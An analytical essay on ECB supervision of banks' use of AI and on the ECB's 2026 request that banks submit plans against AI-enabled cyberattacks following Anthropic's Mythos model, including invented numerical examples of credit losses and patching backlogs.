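The last failure costs the bank money. Suppose it lends €10,000 each to 2,000 self-employed customers, and the model predicts that 3% will default but 6% do. The bank then has 60 more defaults than it allowed for when it set its interest rates, on loans worth €600,000 before it recovers anything.

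A bank of this size can easily absorb such a loss, and a supervisor might not treat the amount as material. The missing test is more serious, because a similar error could cost many times more if the bank plans to use the same model for mortgages. A reasonable finding would require the bank to test the model on each main group of borrowers by a set date, and not to use it for mortgages until then.

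### Are the expectations too general?

The 2024 criteria contain many words such as "adequate", "clear" and "sufficient", and almost no numbers. They do not specify how accurate a scoring model must be, how often the bank should test it, or how many of its decisions a person should review. A bank can therefore do everything it believes the ECB wants and still learn from an inspection that it fell short.

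The workshops support this complaint. Banks disagree about what explainability means, and some count an after-the-fact explanation as human oversight, so the expectations have not given them a common standard. Two Joint Supervisory Teams could also judge the same controls differently, although comparing banks in targeted reviews should reduce that risk.

The usual argument against detailed rules is that banks and their uses of AI differ too much. In *AI Principles*, the commentator ecbwatch argues that a credit-scoring system and a customer-service chatbot need different controls, that banks with different business models may organise those controls differently, and that the ECB should avoid being too prescriptive. Banks can also meet numerical requirements without proper review. If the ECB required staff to review 10% of automated decisions, a bank could comply by having them approve that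 10% without reading them.

Similar reasoning supports applying the same standards to every technology. Machado said, "We do not supervise technologies." A bank loses the same money on a bad loan whether a neural network, an old scorecard or a loan officer approved it. Special rules for AI would also require a definition of AI, and the uncertainty over logistic regression shows how hard it is to write one. Banks might choose a worse method because it fell just outside the definition, and the rules would soon be out of date.

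But neutral standards should still be specific. Machado did not think banks' existing frameworks were enough for AI. Neutrality is compatible with that view if every method has to meet the same standard but the evidence can vary. For example, every lending method should predict losses reliably. A bank can inspect its own scorecard line by line, but with a supplier's opaque model it has to rely more on testing the results.

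The objection is therefore only partly right. A bank can already tell that it is failing if nobody is responsible for a model or if it has never assessed the supplier, but it cannot easily tell when it has done enough. The ECB could make this clearer without setting fixed quotas, by saying what counts as human oversight for different kinds of decision and by publishing anonymised examples of controls that inspectors found inadequate. The 2024 report has 14 boxes of good practice but no comparable collection of failures, which would probably teach banks more about how much is enough.

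## The 2026 demand for plans against AI-enabled cyberattacks

On 7 July 2026 Buch wrote to the chief executives of the significant institutions and asked each bank to submit a plan by 31 October for defending against cyberattacks that use advanced AI. The letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), followed three months of growing concern about one AI model.

### From Mythos to the letter

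In April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, according to The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws*. Anthropic limited access to the partners in its Project Glasswing and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to The Star's *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026). JPMorgan Chase was the only bank Anthropic had publicly named among them.

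ECB supervisors were already questioning banks about their preparedness in April. On 13 May Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the Supervisory Board, called Mythos "a game-changer in cybersecurity" in *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint* (2026). Buch told De Masi that the ECB held an industry event on 26 May to raise banks' awareness, share good practices and discuss what banks should focus on. Before the event, Elderson said that cybersecurity issues the ECB had raised for years now had to be "dealt with faster", according to Bloomberg Law's *ECB Convenes Banks to Fix Flaws Exposed by AI Models, FT Says* (2026). A week after the event, he said in *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI* (2026) that some banks' preparedness was still weak, and announced that a letter to chief executives would follow.

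The ESRB adopted a formal warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July, the same day as Buch's letter. It had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The warning mentions the ECB's request and the October deadline, so the two bodies evidently coordinated.

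### Why old weaknesses matter more

Buch's reasoning is mainly about how long banks have to fix a software flaw before attackers learn to exploit it. Banks normally have a while after the flaw is discovered to install a fix, called a patch. Software makers often get 90 days to produce the patch before the flaw becomes public, according to the ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). Human experts used to need days or weeks to turn a flaw into a working attack, but frontier models can do it in minutes or hours.

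Elderson raised two further problems. A model can identify the flaw that a published patch repairs, which endangers every bank that has not yet installed the patch. A model can also combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, so a bank can no longer safely leave all its minor flaws for later.

Buch wrote that these developments "do not introduce entirely new risks" but greatly increase the speed and scale of existing ones. For example, an outdated server that a bank planned to replace in 2028 may have been tolerable when few people had the skill to attack it, but it is more dangerous now. Buch therefore asked banks to promptly address the IT and security weaknesses that supervisors had already found in inspections, targeted reviews and the 2024 cyber stress test.

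The stress test covered 109 banks. In June 2026, about two years later, Elderson reported that banks had dealt with almost three-quarters of the findings, leaving more than a quarter open.

The case for urgency rests on what the models can do rather than on losses at banks. Elderson acknowledged that no cyberattack had yet threatened the viability of a major bank, but waiting for one that did would be unwise because replacing old systems takes years. The ESRB expects attackers to obtain comparable models eventually, through leaks, theft, independent development or open release. It also expects AI to strengthen defences gradually, but to help attackers more in the short to medium term.

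### What a plan must contain

Each plan should build on the bank's existing cyber strategy and set out concrete measures, the resources for them, who is responsible and when the work will be done. Buch based the request on DORA but offered the actions in the annex "for consideration". A bank can therefore choose different actions, though it still has to cover the same areas.

In the short term, a bank should identify its IT assets, including open-source components and suppliers' software, and keep as few as possible exposed to the internet. It should fix the most exposed systems first and then the rest, since attacks can also start inside the bank. It should prepare to install more patches more often, with enough staff and a procedure for urgent changes that keeps systems stable. It should also monitor access records and network traffic more closely for signs of an attack.

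Banks should also check whether their technology providers are ready to disclose and repair flaws faster, and should write the required speed into contracts. Third-party providers were involved in about 20% of major cyber incidents at euro area banks, according to ECB figures in EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026).

The structural work starts from the assumption that some attackers will get in. Banks should divide their networks so that one break-in does not give access to everything, and keep checking the identity of users and devices. They should replace old or unsupported systems, or protect them with extra controls where replacement is not feasible. They should test their backups and rehearse recovery from fast, large-scale attacks, ransomware and the loss of a cloud service. Buch also wants banks to share information about flaws and attacks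 through existing trusted channels.

Buch placed the main responsibility on the management body, which should assess whether the bank has the budget, staff, tools and capacity to make changes fast enough, and may need to reconsider the bank's IT investments. A lack of awareness is unlikely to be the obstacle, so a plan that merely declared cybersecurity a priority would add little. In a global survey that Elderson cited, 86% of banks' chief risk officers named cybersecurity and technology risk as a top priority for the next 12 months, against 62% for credit risk.

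Banks should also update the measures and limits in their risk appetite frameworks, including those related to more frequent patching. A bank might limit how many days a critical flaw can go unpatched on an internet-facing system. The framework should cover both the bank's own use of frontier models and its indirect exposure to them. Buch suggested that banks also consider whether their lending policies still reflect the risks, presumably because a cyberattack could leave a borrower unable to repay.

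Banks may use AI for defence, for example to scan for flaws, but they should first assess a tool's benefits and risks thoroughly, and then use it with safeguards, validation and human oversight. Oversight takes time, which banks are short of. A sensible compromise would be to let AI quickly search for and rank flaws, but require a person's approval before it changes a critical system.

### An invented example of a patching backlog

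Suppose a bank can fix 150 serious flaws a month and 120 new ones arrive, so it keeps up. If arrivals triple to 360, its backlog grows by 210 a month. After six months it has 1,260 unfixed flaws, which would take more than eight months to clear even if no new ones arrived.

A policy of fixing every serious flaw within 30 days would not help, because the bank does not have the staff to carry it out. Even if it increased its capacity by half, to 225 fixes a month, the backlog would still grow by 135 a month. To stop the growth, it would need to fix 360 a month, 2.4 times its original capacity. This is why Buch asked for named responsibilities and resources as well as measures.

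While it is short of staff, the bank also needs to decide which flaws to fix first. Suppose a quarter of the new flaws, 90 a month, are on systems exposed to the internet. If the bank fixes flaws in the order they arrive, about 315 of the 1,260 left after six months will be on exposed systems. If it fixes the exposed ones first, it can fix all 90 every month plus 60 others, which leaves the same total backlog but far fewer flaws that attackers can reach.

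Structural work reduces the number of flaws the bank receives. If the bank retired the old systems that produce a third of them, it would receive 240 each month, and the backlog would grow by 90 a month instead of 210.

In May, Elderson urged banks to fix even flaws once considered minor "right away". The bank in the example cannot do that, and treating every flaw as urgent would leave it with no order of priority. Buch's July request for prioritised scanning and repair is more realistic. But Elderson's concern still applies to the low-priority flaws, because attackers may be able to combine them. Dividing up the network limits the damage attackers can do until those flaws are fixed.

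The bank could also save time by testing patches less before installing them, but a faulty patch can cause an outage. The ESRB warned that banks may have to choose between this risk and remaining exposed to attacks. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, including at financial firms.

A safer way to free capacity is to postpone other IT projects. EconoTimes reported that in December 2026 the British bank HSBC decided to postpone non-mandatory system changes to focus on cybersecurity. Small banks have less IT work to postpone. Elderson accepted that they may struggle to match larger banks' IT budgets but said this was no reason for inaction.

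### What the ECB gave in return

The ECB moved the deadline for its annual IT Risk Questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 so banks could concentrate on the plans. Buch also offered to consider, case by case, adjusting other supervisory work such as on-site inspections and deep dives. The adjustments could extend to follow-up on earlier findings outside the letter's focus areas, if it would take up much of a bank's IT risk staff time.

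The concession is useful but modest. Banks still have to complete the questionnaire, and the people who fill it in may not be the ones who install patches. Adjusting inspections could free more time, but no bank can count on that in advance. The delay also meant that supervisors had to start assessing the plans without the new questionnaire data.

### Preparing for a model that banks could not use

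The ECB asked banks to prepare for attacks by models that they could not use to test their own systems. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* (2026) raised this objection in May, noting that DORA gives European banks no right of access to such a tool. Large US banks, meanwhile, were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their data systems and rushing to fix scores of them, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal.

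Elderson replied that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction" and that it made it even more important for banks to act. They could search for flaws with the AI tools they already had, install patches faster and update their plans for severe disruption. They could also learn from the EU and national cybersecurity authorities, and from the changing priorities of banks that did have access.

The reply is convincing for most of what Buch later asked for. A bank does not need Mythos to list its systems, hire staff or test its backups. It also benefits when software makers use the model to find flaws and publish patches. The reply is weaker for software that a bank has written itself, because no outside maker will look for flaws in it. A bank with a better model has an advantage there, and a European bank using older tools may miss flaws without knowing it.

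The ESRB partly agreed with the objection. It called for measures to give the EU and its member states adequate and timely access to new frontier models, and warned against arrangements that favour certain institutions or jurisdictions. Theurer, a Bundesbank official, had urged the European Commission and governments in April to request access officially, according to The Star's *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says* (2026).

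Access has changed since then, but apparently not for euro area banks. In April, sources told Reuters that European banks would get Mythos within days or weeks. In June, the US export order that Lagarde described also cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, while some early testers kept the preview version, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026).

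In July Anthropic said it had begun offering a newer version, Mythos 5, outside the United States, according to a report on Euronext. But very few banks in Britain had access, and these were mainly the local operations of US lenders. ENISA had gained access by 10 September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). That may help banks indirectly if ENISA passes on what it learns, but it does not let them test their own systems. By early December there was no public report of a euro area bank gaining access.

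BNP Paribas and other European institutions are helping the French company Mistral develop an alternative cybersecurity model, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic’s Mythos*. CPO Magazine reported that OpenAI said it would offer dozens of organisations in the EU a model of comparable power. Both alternatives weaken the objection, although a model still in development could not help banks write plans due in October.

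### The assessment of the plans

Each bank's Joint Supervisory Team discusses the plan with the bank and monitors its progress. The ECB also compares the banks' plans to identify trends and gaps, and intends to share its conclusions with the banks. The comparison should help supervisors spot a bank that expects far more patches but plans no extra staff.

According to EconoTimes, Buch said on 7 December that the assessment begun in the autumn was still under way. The ECB had published no results by then.
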